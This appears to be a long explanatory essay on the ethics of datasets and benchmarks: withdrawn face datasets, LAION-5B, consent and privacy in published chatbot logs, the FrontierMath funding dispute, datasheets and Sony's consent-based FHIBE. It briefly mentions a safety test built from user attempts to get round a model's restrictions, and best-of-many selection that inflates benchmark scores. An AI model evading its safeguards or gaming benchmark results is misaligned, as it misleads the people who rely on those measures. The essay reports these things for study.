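Removing a dataset without an announcement is quick and draws little attention to the data, which may protect the people in it. But users can't tell whether the makers object to further use or have just stopped paying for a website. After the 2019 takedowns, Peng and colleagues found only filler text on the MS-Celeb-1M website, and the Duke dataset's page no longer loaded. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) treats three of 40 well-known image datasets as withdrawn because their original links no longer worked. One of the three is Food-101, a collection of pictures of meals, but its page had probably just moved.

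A student wrote on Reddit in 2019 that the Duke dataset was "listed as unavailable" and asked whether anyone had a copy for a thesis. The terms of use often disappear along with the data. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M prohibited users from distributing the dataset or its derivatives, but after the takedown the licence was available only in a web archive. In October 2026, *How Private is Private?* treated the derivative MS1MV2 as licensed for research, although whoever first shared it seems to have broken Microsoft's terms.

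Explaining why a dataset was withdrawn gives reviewers and users a reason to refuse it. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images asked people to stop using it and delete their copies, but Microsoft and Duke made no such request on their datasets' pages. Carlo Tomasi apologized for DukeMTMC in a student newspaper, which a researcher abroad would be unlikely to see. Makers who explain a withdrawal have to admit a fault in public, which can invite lawsuits, and they still rely on users to comply.

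Restricted access keeps the data available for serious work. The makers can review each request, as the NIH does for the HeLa genome, and refuse uses they did not intend. But someone has to review requests for years, and established institutions may get approval more easily than students or outside critics. The restriction also doesn't affect copies that people downloaded while the dataset was freely available.

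LAION-5B is the best-known dataset to have been withdrawn, corrected and released again. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion links to pictures, with captions. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had already found pornography, pictures of rape and racist slurs in its smaller predecessor. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took it down. In August 2024 LAION released a new version without 2,236 links that child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers had helped to identify.

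Correction suited this case because the illegal images were a tiny part of the list, and users could clean their copies by comparing them with the corrected list. Correction did not give the other people pictured any choice about being included. Users may also ignore a corrected version, as nearly all developers did with the cleaned ImageNet.

### Proposals for deprecation

To deprecate a dataset is to tell its users formally that they should stop using it. Luccioni and colleagues, in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021), proposed that makers publish a report with six parts:

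- the reasons for the decision, including the risks of further use;
- a plan for carrying it out and limiting the effects on people who depend on the data;
- a way to appeal;
- a timetable;
- rules for what happens to the data afterwards, including who may see any copy that the makers keep;
- checks by journals and conferences on papers that use the dataset.

They also proposed a central repository that records changes and deprecations, with a permanent identifier for each dataset so that people can still find the deprecation notice after the data are gone. Peng and colleagues examined how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had such an identifier. Only six of the 60 papers they checked gave a web address or other means of access.

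A benchmark's makers may have left the field or lost interest, so *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups keep lists of deprecated benchmarks. Under the proposal, these bodies would have to be especially open about their reasons, because their motives may differ from the makers'. A competitor, for example, might want a rival's benchmark on the list.

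Checks at publication probably have the most force, since researchers need to publish. According to *Beyond Real Faces*, two leading computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, now caution against using retracted data. Springer Nature went further with the autism photographs. It concluded that the dataset was unreliable and that Piosenka had collected the images without consent, and it searched its publications for papers that had used the dataset. By March 2026 it had retracted 38 publications, with some work still to finish, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*. Another publisher, the IEEE, attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, while several papers elsewhere had no notice.

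Experience with retracted papers suggests that notices reduce use but do not end it. Journals have long had formal retraction procedures, yet *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that later work had cited 212 of 400 retracted papers at least a year after their retraction. It also estimated that nearly half of the retracted health and biology papers it looked for were in a collection used to train language models. For 79 per cent of a sample of these papers, the collection contained no mention of the retraction.

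### The argument against withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset can destroy the evidence that it was harmful. Crawford and Paglen objected to "disappearing datasets" because researchers need to study the material behind systems that affect people's lives. Prabhu and Birhane could audit 80 Million Tiny Images because it was online. Birhane writes that they had advocated removing its offensive categories, and that the decision to withdraw the whole dataset raised further questions. The 2026 comparison of MS1MV3 with WebFace42M would have been impossible if every copy of Microsoft's pictures had been deleted.

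Withdrawal also prevents people from checking old results. Barenstein found the error in the COMPAS file three years after its release because he could still download it. When *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on detecting strokes from faces in June 2026, the notice stated that the underlying data could "no longer be verified through [their] original source". A reader who suspects an error in such a paper cannot rerun the analysis, but a company that downloaded the data before they were withdrawn can still use them in private.

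These are good reasons to preserve a dataset, but it doesn't have to stay on a public website. Under Luccioni and colleagues' proposal, an archive could keep a sequestered copy and show it only to approved researchers. The archive would have to pay for storage and decide whom to trust, and it could not ordinarily hold illegal images. It would also keep pictures of people who want them deleted. Historians might need only a face dataset's documentation, file list and a small sample, but rerunning an old experiment requires all the pictures.

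### What a data subject can obtain

| Stage | What the person may obtain | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | A chance to refuse, if the makers ask | Collections whose makers do not ask |
| While the dataset is online | Deletion of her pictures by the makers | Copies that others have downloaded |
| After withdrawal | Removal of copies from sites that agree | Private copies and file-sharing networks |
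| After someone derives a new dataset | Deletion by its makers, if she can find them | Versions she has never heard of |
| After training | A regulator's order to delete the model | Copies of the model held by others |

People usually have to discover that they are in a dataset before they can ask for anything. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a maker who has published the data must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it. The right does not apply where erasure would seriously impair scientific research. In the United States, a copyright holder often has more power than the person pictured. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a collection that included photographs of a girl from a Canadian dental journal. The girl had agreed to the journal's use of them. Kaggle kept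 the collection up after Adrian Barnett, a statistician, told the company that it was scientific nonsense, but removed it in 2026 after the journal complained about copyright.

Deleting pictures does not remove their influence from a model that has already learned from them. In ordinary training, a program repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ(wₜ)

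Here wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the direction in which the error on the current batch of pictures rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. If a woman's photograph is in the tenth batch, it changes the weights at that step, and the program calculates every later step from the changed weights. Subtracting the tenth step at the end would therefore not give the weights that the program would have reached without her photograph. Training again from the start without her pictures reliably removes their influence. Faster "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model to approximate that result, but it is hard to verify that they have removed all of the influence.

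Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the maker of Ever, a photo-storage app, agreed to delete photographs stored by users who had closed their accounts, and the face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. That worked because one company held both the pictures and the models, but nobody could enforce such an order against everyone who has downloaded a public model.

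Retraining might also help the person less than she expects, because in Dulhanty and Wong's test ArcFace was only slightly better at finding people who had been in its training data.

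## Benchmarks for language models and the people who supply them

Since about 2020, developers have compared language models mainly on written tasks. The makers of these tests got their text by copying what people had written for other reasons, offering a free chatbot in return for conversations, or asking experts to write questions.

### Exam questions in MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test usually called MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, and workers on Mechanical Turk scored 34.5 per cent. The team estimated that experts would score about 90 per cent, a level that leading models have since reached.

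Students collected the questions by hand from free sources online. Many were practice questions for American exams, including the licensing exams for doctors and psychologists. Others came from university courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention asking the question writers for permission when they describe the collection. The students put an open licence on the files, but it could cover only rights they held, as with the Flickr users who licensed pictures of their friends.

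MMLU's files give each question's subject but not its source. This does little harm to the people who wrote the questions, since they had put them online for people to practise on and MMLU reveals nothing private about them. It matters more to users of the test, who can't easily look up the original when they doubt an answer. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, and they found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked.

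### Bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a test of programming from work that people had already done on GitHub. They made it in three steps:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that fixed a reported problem and that also changed the project's tests.
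3. They ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

After filtering, SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks. In each one, the model gets the original report of a problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the project's tests then pass. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 45 tasks, or 1.96 per cent.

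The programmers had published their code under open-source licences, which allow strangers, including companies, to copy and change it. Each task's label includes the pull request number, so anyone can find the original discussion and the people who took part. This is a much better record than MMLU's. Permission is less clear for people who only reported a bug, since they did not choose the project's licence and were writing to its maintainers.

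Text written for colleagues can also make poor test questions. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) mentions vague reports and tests so specific that they can reject a correct fix. In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version with 500 tasks kept from the 1,699 that 93 programmers had checked.

### Conversations with chatbots

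In 2023 a team based largely at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a free website where anyone could talk to language models without registering. In one part, Chatbot Arena, users compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations held from April to August of that year as *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. The conversations came from 210,479 internet addresses, a rough count of the users.

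Visitors had to accept the terms of use. A later copy of the site's code on Hugging Face contains a notice of a few sentences, in which the service "reserves the right to distribute" users' dialogue under a Creative Commons or similar licence. The 2023 notice may have been worded differently.

Zheng and colleagues made a benchmark from some of the prompts that visitors typed. They had a language model rate prompts from 1 to 10 for how well they would test skills such as problem-solving. Human votes supported the ratings, with GPT-4 beating the weaker GPT-3.5 on 52 per cent of the top-rated prompts but only 22 per cent of the lowest-rated. The team then kept the 200 hardest prompts, which three models all rated highly. It also built a safety test from 50 conversations in which users had tried to get round a model's restrictions.

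For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) were more explicit with users. Before visitors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they saw a screen explaining what data the team would collect, use, share and keep. A second box asked them to confirm the sentence "I agree that my data may be published or shared." The team published 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and reserved 14,743 others for a benchmark called WildBench.

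### Personal details in the chats

Both teams tried to remove personal details. According to the Hugging Face description of *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, software replaced people's names with labels such as "NAME_1", though researchers can apply for the unredacted text. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and other details in ten languages. They also replaced each internet address with a hash, a code computed from the address.

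The same address always gives the same hash, so researchers can link one user's conversations without knowing the address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) does this with a larger release of WildChat that runs to July 2025, but treats the results with caution because an address does not always belong to one person. Linking conversations makes it easier to identify a user, who might mention her employer in one and an illness in another. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that others could link conversations, but say that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual.

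Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, tested how well personal details had been removed from WildChat. They ran a commercial detector on 5,000 English conversations, each from a different IP address, and it found identifying details in more than 70 per cent of the queries. That figure overstates the danger, because most of the details were names of people and organisations, and many of the people were characters in stories. But the rarer finds, such as email and home addresses, were almost all correct. Many of them belonged to real people, and one was a real passport number.

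Almost 15 per cent of queries touched on sensitive subjects that such detectors don't look for, like drug use or sexual preferences. GPT-4 sorted the queries, and it was right about 87 per cent of the time in a sample the team checked by hand.

Some of the people exposed had never used the chatbot. In one example, with the names changed, a lecturer had pasted in notes for a recommendation letter that included a student's mark. *WildVis* (2024) describes a public tool that searches both datasets, so people can look for information about themselves or others.

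### Whether a click is enough

The case for accepting the click as consent is fairly strong for WildChat. Users had a notice before they typed anything, whereas most people in the scraped face datasets had none. The second box took seconds to read, and users who refused lost only access to a free service. A signed form would have required names, which would have made the data more dangerous. Zheng and colleagues write that most of their own users were hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, and such people probably understood what a public dataset was.

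The argument against treating a click as consent is that the Belmont Report's standard of consent includes understanding, and a click shows at most that the information was on the screen. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would need hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website she visited. Mireshghallah and colleagues' examples suggest that some users wrote as if nobody else would read their messages, although others may have read the notice and trusted that they would be anonymous.

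Users also could not have known what researchers would study. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M to study hostility towards chatbots. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 100,000 conversations from WildChat to study how chatbots fail people. Both are reasonable research, but users gave at most broad consent to them.

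The argument that users consented because they were given notice gets weaker as the terms get longer. Chatbot Arena is now run by a company, Arena Intelligence. Under LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2025), users gave the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to their conversations, including the right to earn money from them. AI model providers could use the conversations to improve their products. The company could change the agreement at its sole discretion, and treated anyone who browsed the site as having read the agreement. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) has since replaced that version. Arena's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to combine users' details with information from data providers and public records.

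Users who dislike such terms have few alternatives. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that leading AI companies train on their customers' conversations, although they do not normally publish those conversations.

WildChat's two steps therefore seem adequate for publishing a user's own words, but they can't cover the student in the recommendation letter, who didn't agree to anything. Arena told users in its 2025 terms not to enter details of identifiable people without permission. That rule makes the user responsible but doesn't protect the person named.

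### Questions from experts

As models improved, makers of benchmarks needed questions that were not already on the web. In autumn 2024, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, invited specialists to submit questions for Humanity's Last Exam. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become an author of the paper. The final set has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, so most accepted questions won no prize money.

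Contributors knew who was running the project and that most of the questions would be public. But a question went to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it, so questions with wrong official answers could easily reach review. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, used 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. Most of its 5,000 conversations about health are artificial, which avoids the need for patients' own messages. For each conversation, the doctors wrote criteria for a good reply and assigned points to each criterion. For example, a reply might earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about medicines, and lose 6 for recommending a dangerous drug. A reply that mentions the ambulance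 and recommends the drug would score 4 out of 15, or 27 per cent. The paper has twelve authors, so nearly all the doctors contributed their judgement without becoming authors.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, presented FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, with answers that a program could check. The institute kept the problems secret because a model that had seen them in training could repeat the answers. At the time, models solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI.

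The institute had advertised $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email the problems or write them in online editors. These precautions gave many of them the impression that no AI company would see their work.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote to a new version of its paper. In January a contractor for Epoch AI, posting on the forum LessWrong as "Meemi", complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding From OpenAI* quotes the contractor's view that people should know how their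 work might be used "when choosing whether to work on a benchmark". Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six contributors had told her they were not informed (AINews).

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. As Fortune (2025) reported, he said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented the institute from disclosing the funding earlier. He also wrote that some mathematicians had heard that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

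- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It had the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
- The contract had not stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

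Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI in public, but that excuse largely fails because it could have told every mathematician what kind of customer was buying the problems.

Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that its employees had described them as "strongly held out". A contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. A company can also raise its score without training on the problems, by testing several versions of a model and choosing the best. If OpenAI tested ten equally good versions on 300 problems, and each had a one-in-four chance of solving any problem, luck alone would raise the best score to about 29 per cent. The 50 reserved solutions allow only a rough independent check, because a score of 25 per cent on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points.

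No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said at the time that he believed the o3 score, but outsiders could not check it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25 per cent in Epoch AI's results by September 2025, with GPT-5 the closest at 24.83 per cent. OpenAI's figure may have been higher because OpenAI used more computing power or a different selection of problems.

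### What changed afterwards

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access to the data before they took part, and began writing to existing contributors individually. It kept OpenAI as a customer, since OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems. Some mathematicians wanted a clearer break from this arrangement. Ericson (2025), in *Open open benchmarks*, suggested that they create tests without non-disclosure agreements, and added that the work would not make money. If the problems were public, everyone could check the answers, but companies could also train on them.

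Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark of unsolved problems that a named editorial board helped choose. Because the problems are unsolved, no sponsor can buy early access to the solutions.

Secrecy had also hidden mistakes in the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that a 2026 audit by Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the original FrontierMath problems. The models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking stayed much the same.

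Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the hardest group of problems, Tier 4, which Epoch AI launched in July 2025. Epoch AI thought AI might not solve some of them for decades. The following May, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported a system that had solved 23 of 48. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems so that the developers never saw them. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated that month.

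### Payment, authorship and withdrawal

| Benchmark | What the suppliers received | Whether they can tell which companies use it | Whether they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Nothing | No, because anyone can download it | At most by a copyright complaint |
| SWE-bench | Public credit on GitHub | No, because anyone can download it | Not in practice, since the code's licences stay in force |
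| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free use of chatbots | No, although the makers ask downloaders for their names and employers | Only if the makers agree to act |
| WildChat | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No | The consent screens offered no procedure |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Authorship, and prizes for up to 550 questions | No, because most questions are public | Hardly, after publication |
| FrontierMath | Fees, and authorship for some | They know about OpenAI's access, since January 2025 | No, because OpenAI owns the problems |

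The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M allows the dataset's makers to order anyone who downloaded it to delete their copy. A user who wanted her conversations deleted would first have to show which were hers, which is difficult on a site without accounts. The licence also forbids passing the data on, but someone else has uploaded a complete copy to Hugging Face as *lmsys-chat-1m*.

Payment resolves more of the consent concerns about FrontierMath than about the chats, because the mathematicians sold their problems, and sellers do not usually control what a buyer does. The problems contain nothing private, and Epoch AI did use them as a test, as promised. But a mathematician might sell a problem for an independent measure of AI and refuse to sell it to a company that builds AI, so a fee does not make up for failing to disclose that such a company was involved.

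The contractor who started the dispute believed that some people credited on the FrontierMath paper had not known who was paying for the benchmark. If so, the credit made their position worse, because it put their names on a test that readers thought was independent of the companies whose models it tested.

Early disclosure matters more because these tests are useful for only a short time. Even if Epoch AI now let a Tier 4 author withdraw a problem, models would already have solved it and the companies would already have their scores.

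## Datasets built with consent and documented origins

Since 2018, researchers have tried to avoid repeating these histories. They have written forms that prompt dataset makers to record where data came from and what the people in it agreed to, and a few teams have collected new data from people who knew what it was for. Sony AI, a research division of the Japanese electronics company, went furthest in collecting data this way, with a set of photographs released in November 2025.

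### Datasheets for datasets

Manufacturers supply a datasheet with even the simplest electronic component. It tells an engineer who has never met the maker what voltage a capacitor can stand, for example. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. Their form has dozens of questions, from why the makers created the dataset to who will maintain it. For data about people, it includes these:

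- Did an ethics review board examine the project, and what did it decide?
- Did the makers notify the people, and in what exact words?
- Did the people consent, and to what exact words?
- Can they revoke their consent, either entirely or for certain uses?
- Has anyone analysed how the dataset might affect them?

The exact wording of a consent request lets later users check whether their purpose falls within what people agreed to, but they still have to respect those limits. JAFFE's terms of use limited its photographs to non-commercial research, but Kate Crawford, who co-wrote the datasheets proposal, exhibited them without asking the women pictured.

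Gebru and colleagues tested the datasheet questions for about a year, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. They acknowledge that an honest datasheet can expose a dataset's makers to legal risk, which gives those with the most to disclose the strongest reason not to fill it in.

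### A datasheet written afterwards

Gebru and colleagues tested the form by filling it out for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the 2007 collection of news photographs. They chose this dataset largely because its makers had documented it well, and they worked from published papers and its website.

| Question | What they could establish |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | The US National Science Foundation |
| How did the makers choose the pictures? | Software copied news articles and detected faces, and a person took the names from the captions |
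| Who is in it? | 77.5 per cent men and 83.5 per cent white people, by crowd workers' estimates in a later study |
| Did an ethics board review it? | "Unknown" |
| Did anyone notify the people? | "Unknown", although another answer states that nobody explicitly informed them |
| Did they consent? | No, because the pictures were already public |
| Has anyone analysed the effects on them? | "Unknown" |

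The people who wrote the datasheet could recover almost all the technical history, because the dataset's makers had published it so that other researchers could repeat the work. The record of permission was mostly missing. The datasheet is careful, though it gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. It also describes the risk of harm as minimal because the data were already public, reasoning that critics of face datasets reject. But it advises against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. A datasheet written afterwards can warn users in this way, but it cannot replace asking people for consent beforehand.

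### How well people fill in the forms

Dataset makers document the contents of their data far more often than they document consent. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) scores how often the documentation in repositories includes each item on a list, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Descriptions of the examples scored 0.92 and descriptions of earlier uses scored 0.95, but information about consent scored 0.05 where the data concerned people. When that information is missing, readers cannot tell whether the makers had no consent or did not report it. No repository had a named funder for more than 16 per cent of its datasets.

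*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which only five of 100 papers introducing datasets with human subjects mentioned any ethics review. It also notes that some popular repositories, including Zenodo, see their role as storing data and do not review it at all. Hugging Face offers a template for a "dataset card", but uploaders can leave most of it empty.

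Conferences have more power because researchers need to publish. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring researchers who submit new datasets to describe them in Croissant, a format that software can read. The basic format covers details such as a dataset's name, licence, files and columns, but has no required field for consent. Software can check that the file loads correctly, but not whether the people in the data consented. The conference's checklist does ask about ethics approval for research with human subjects, but a team that copied photographs from the web may decide that the question does not apply.

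Two proposals from 2025 would make documentation easier to judge. *TEDI* turns it into a series of checks, such as whether a document mentions a process for removing a person's record or an independent ethics review. The checks make datasets easy to compare, but a maker can pass each with one vague sentence, which is why Gebru and colleagues had worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* argues that datasheets do not measure quality and that many authors describe their annotators, the people who label the data, only superficially.

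Medical image datasets have similar gaps. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known collections against a standard it proposes, and they averaged 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. The score concerns who labelled each image, with what tool and when, not what patients agreed to. Datasheets remain the usual recommendation, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to admit any training dataset to their registers without one.

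### How Sony asked for consent

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE (pronounced "Feebee"), is a dataset for testing whether programs that analyse pictures of people work equally well for different groups. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) explain why they made it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. Companies that wanted to check their programs for bias usually had to either use photographs that others had collected from the web without permission or not check at all.

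The benchmark has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries or areas. An ethics review board approved the project, and collection began in 2023. It worked like this:

1. Three data suppliers recruited adults online. The project page explained the risks, the pay and the plan to publish the pictures before anyone spent time on the task.
2. Applicants had to answer at least two of three English questions correctly, to show that they could understand the forms.
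3. Everyone who appeared in a picture as a subject signed a consent form. It set out how Sony would use and disclose the data, including biometric and sensitive data, and what rights the person had.
4. Whoever held the copyright signed a separate agreement.
5. Each person submitted up to ten pictures, which could be old ones, and described their own age, pronouns, ancestry and appearance.

Keeping the third and fourth steps separate avoids treating a copyright licence as the subject's consent. Sony also told the suppliers not to pay people for recruiting others and not to help anyone through the sign-up, so that nobody would feel pressured or rushed.

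The English test addressed the risk that a poor translation could undermine consent. In Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, dataset makers described having to rely on translators. But the test also excluded people who do not read English, so the participants from many countries are probably more educated than the general population there.

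Participants in Sony's image dataset can revoke their consent at any time, for any reason, and keep their payment. Sony gives this right to everyone, including people in countries whose privacy laws do not require it. When someone withdraws, Sony removes their pictures and, if possible, replaces each with the closest match in pronouns, age group and regional ancestry. People who use the dataset must register with an email address so that Sony can tell them about withdrawals, and the terms require them to delete the withdrawn pictures.

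### Bystanders and private details

Some photographs showed passers-by who had not given consent. Human annotators marked these people, along with number plates, bank cards and other identifying details. A generative model then painted over the marked areas with invented background, prompted to produce "a high-resolution image with no humans or people in it". This changed about 10 per cent of the images, and staff checked the results by eye.

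Blurring faces, as ImageNet's makers had done, would have been simpler but would have left tattoos and birthmarks visible. Xiang and colleagues ran programs on the pictures before and after the painting for four tasks, including detecting faces and outlining bodies, and found no significant difference in the results.

Sony also withheld some of what participants disclosed. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, it publishes height, weight, disability and pregnancy only as overall statistics, and normally does the same for country of residence. However, the published details include nationality and the country where each picture was taken. Faces are also visible, so a stranger might identify someone with a face-search program, even though the terms forbid it.

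### Pay, cost and fraud

Sony required suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time a task took. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. Because the task was short, this could still be a small sum. At a minimum wage of a dollar an hour, for example, 12 times the minimum for a 30-minute task is six dollars. The figures come from the suppliers, which often keep pay information confidential. One dataset maker in Zhao and colleagues' study could not get exact pay rates for this reason.

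Sony bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. It published only about a third of them, so each published image cost about $30. Fixed costs of around $450,000 for quality checks, legal work and a data platform raise that to about $74, not counting the time of the project's 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

Most of the lost images failed for one of three reasons. Sony rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and 5,855, a fifth of all the images it had bought, for problems with the consent or copyright forms. It then removed 3,848 because there were signs that the sender was not the person pictured.

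Fraud is hard to rule out when people submit their own old photographs. After these removals, staff searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found pictures of 14 (3.5 per cent) and removed those people from the dataset. If the rate was the same among the other 1,617, about 57 people in the benchmark have photographs elsewhere online that a stranger could have copied. Some of them would have posted the pictures themselves, so 57 is not an estimate of how many people were included without consent. But Sony cannot be sure that everyone in the dataset agreed to be in it.

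Xiang and colleagues suspect that their ethical choices made fraud more attractive. Suppliers paid more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave participants a reason to submit pictures of older strangers. The removed images were more likely to show older and lighter-skinned people. Photographing volunteers in person would prevent most of this fraud, but it would cost more and produce less varied pictures.

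### Earlier datasets and Casual Conversations

Xiang and colleagues compared their benchmark with 27 datasets of people that researchers had used to study fairness. Most came from the web, directly or through an older dataset, and their makers had withdrawn seven. Only four mention consent. One, Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes around the world, explains how its makers obtained consent but does not give AI as the purpose. Another, the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists made, gives no details of how they obtained consent.

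The closest earlier attempts are Meta's two Casual Conversations video datasets. Meta paid people to talk to a camera and state their age and gender, and trained annotators judged their skin tone. The second version added self-reported disability and language.

| | Casual Conversations | Casual Conversations v2 | Sony's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
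| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Places | Five US cities | Seven countries | 81 countries or areas |
| Share from Africa | 0% | 0% | 44.7% |
| Share from Europe | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Visual variety score | 28.7 | 41.9 | 69.6 |

Meta's datasets include more people, which helps in testing whether a program works equally well for, say, older and younger women. They are less useful for testing programs that analyse whole bodies, because they mostly show heads and shoulders indoors. Sony's team made the comparison and chose the measures, so the comparison naturally favours Sony's strengths. But the team also reports that three large scraped datasets scored between 86.2 and 151.2 for visual variety, well above Sony's own dataset. People who know they are supplying a picture tend to stand in the middle of it and face the camera. Many programs therefore did better on Sony's photographs than on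 scraped ones, and a good score on Sony's may overstate how well a program works on ordinary pictures.

### What the benchmark found

Sony's team tested existing programs on eight tasks, and also tested two models that connect pictures with language. To compare groups, they used the median score of the worst-served group and that of the best-served group:

D = 1 − (median of worst group) / (median of best group)

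The largest gap among combinations of age, pronouns and skin tone was 0.38, where zero means no gap. It occurred in a face detector called MTCNN, whose median score for people aged 60 or over with brown skin who use "he" was therefore 62 per cent of its median for those aged 18 to 29 with very light skin.

Across tasks, programs more often did best for people who were young, light-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst for people who were older, dark-skinned or of African ancestry. Face verification, in which a program decides whether two pictures show the same person, did not always follow this pattern. The team set each program to wrongly accept only one in 1,000 pairs of different people. ArcFace then recognised 98 per cent of matching pairs for the darkest skin tone and 83 per cent for the lightest, although the lightest group had only 69 people. It recognised 98 per cent for people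 who use "he" and 87 per cent for those who use "she". The team traced this second gap to hairstyles, which varied more from picture to picture among people who use "she".

The detailed labels are most useful for explanations like this one. Without them, a developer might try to close the gap by collecting more pictures of women, when training the program to ignore hair could work as well without exposing anyone else. The labels also helped explain why two datasets gave opposite results. Programs for detecting people did better on darker skin in Sony's pictures and on lighter skin in FACET, an earlier dataset from Meta. When Sony's team looked only at pictures in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference between skin tones for one detector.

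The language models made cruder errors. When the team asked BLIP-2 why a person was likeable, it often answered that she was a woman. When asked what crimes a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

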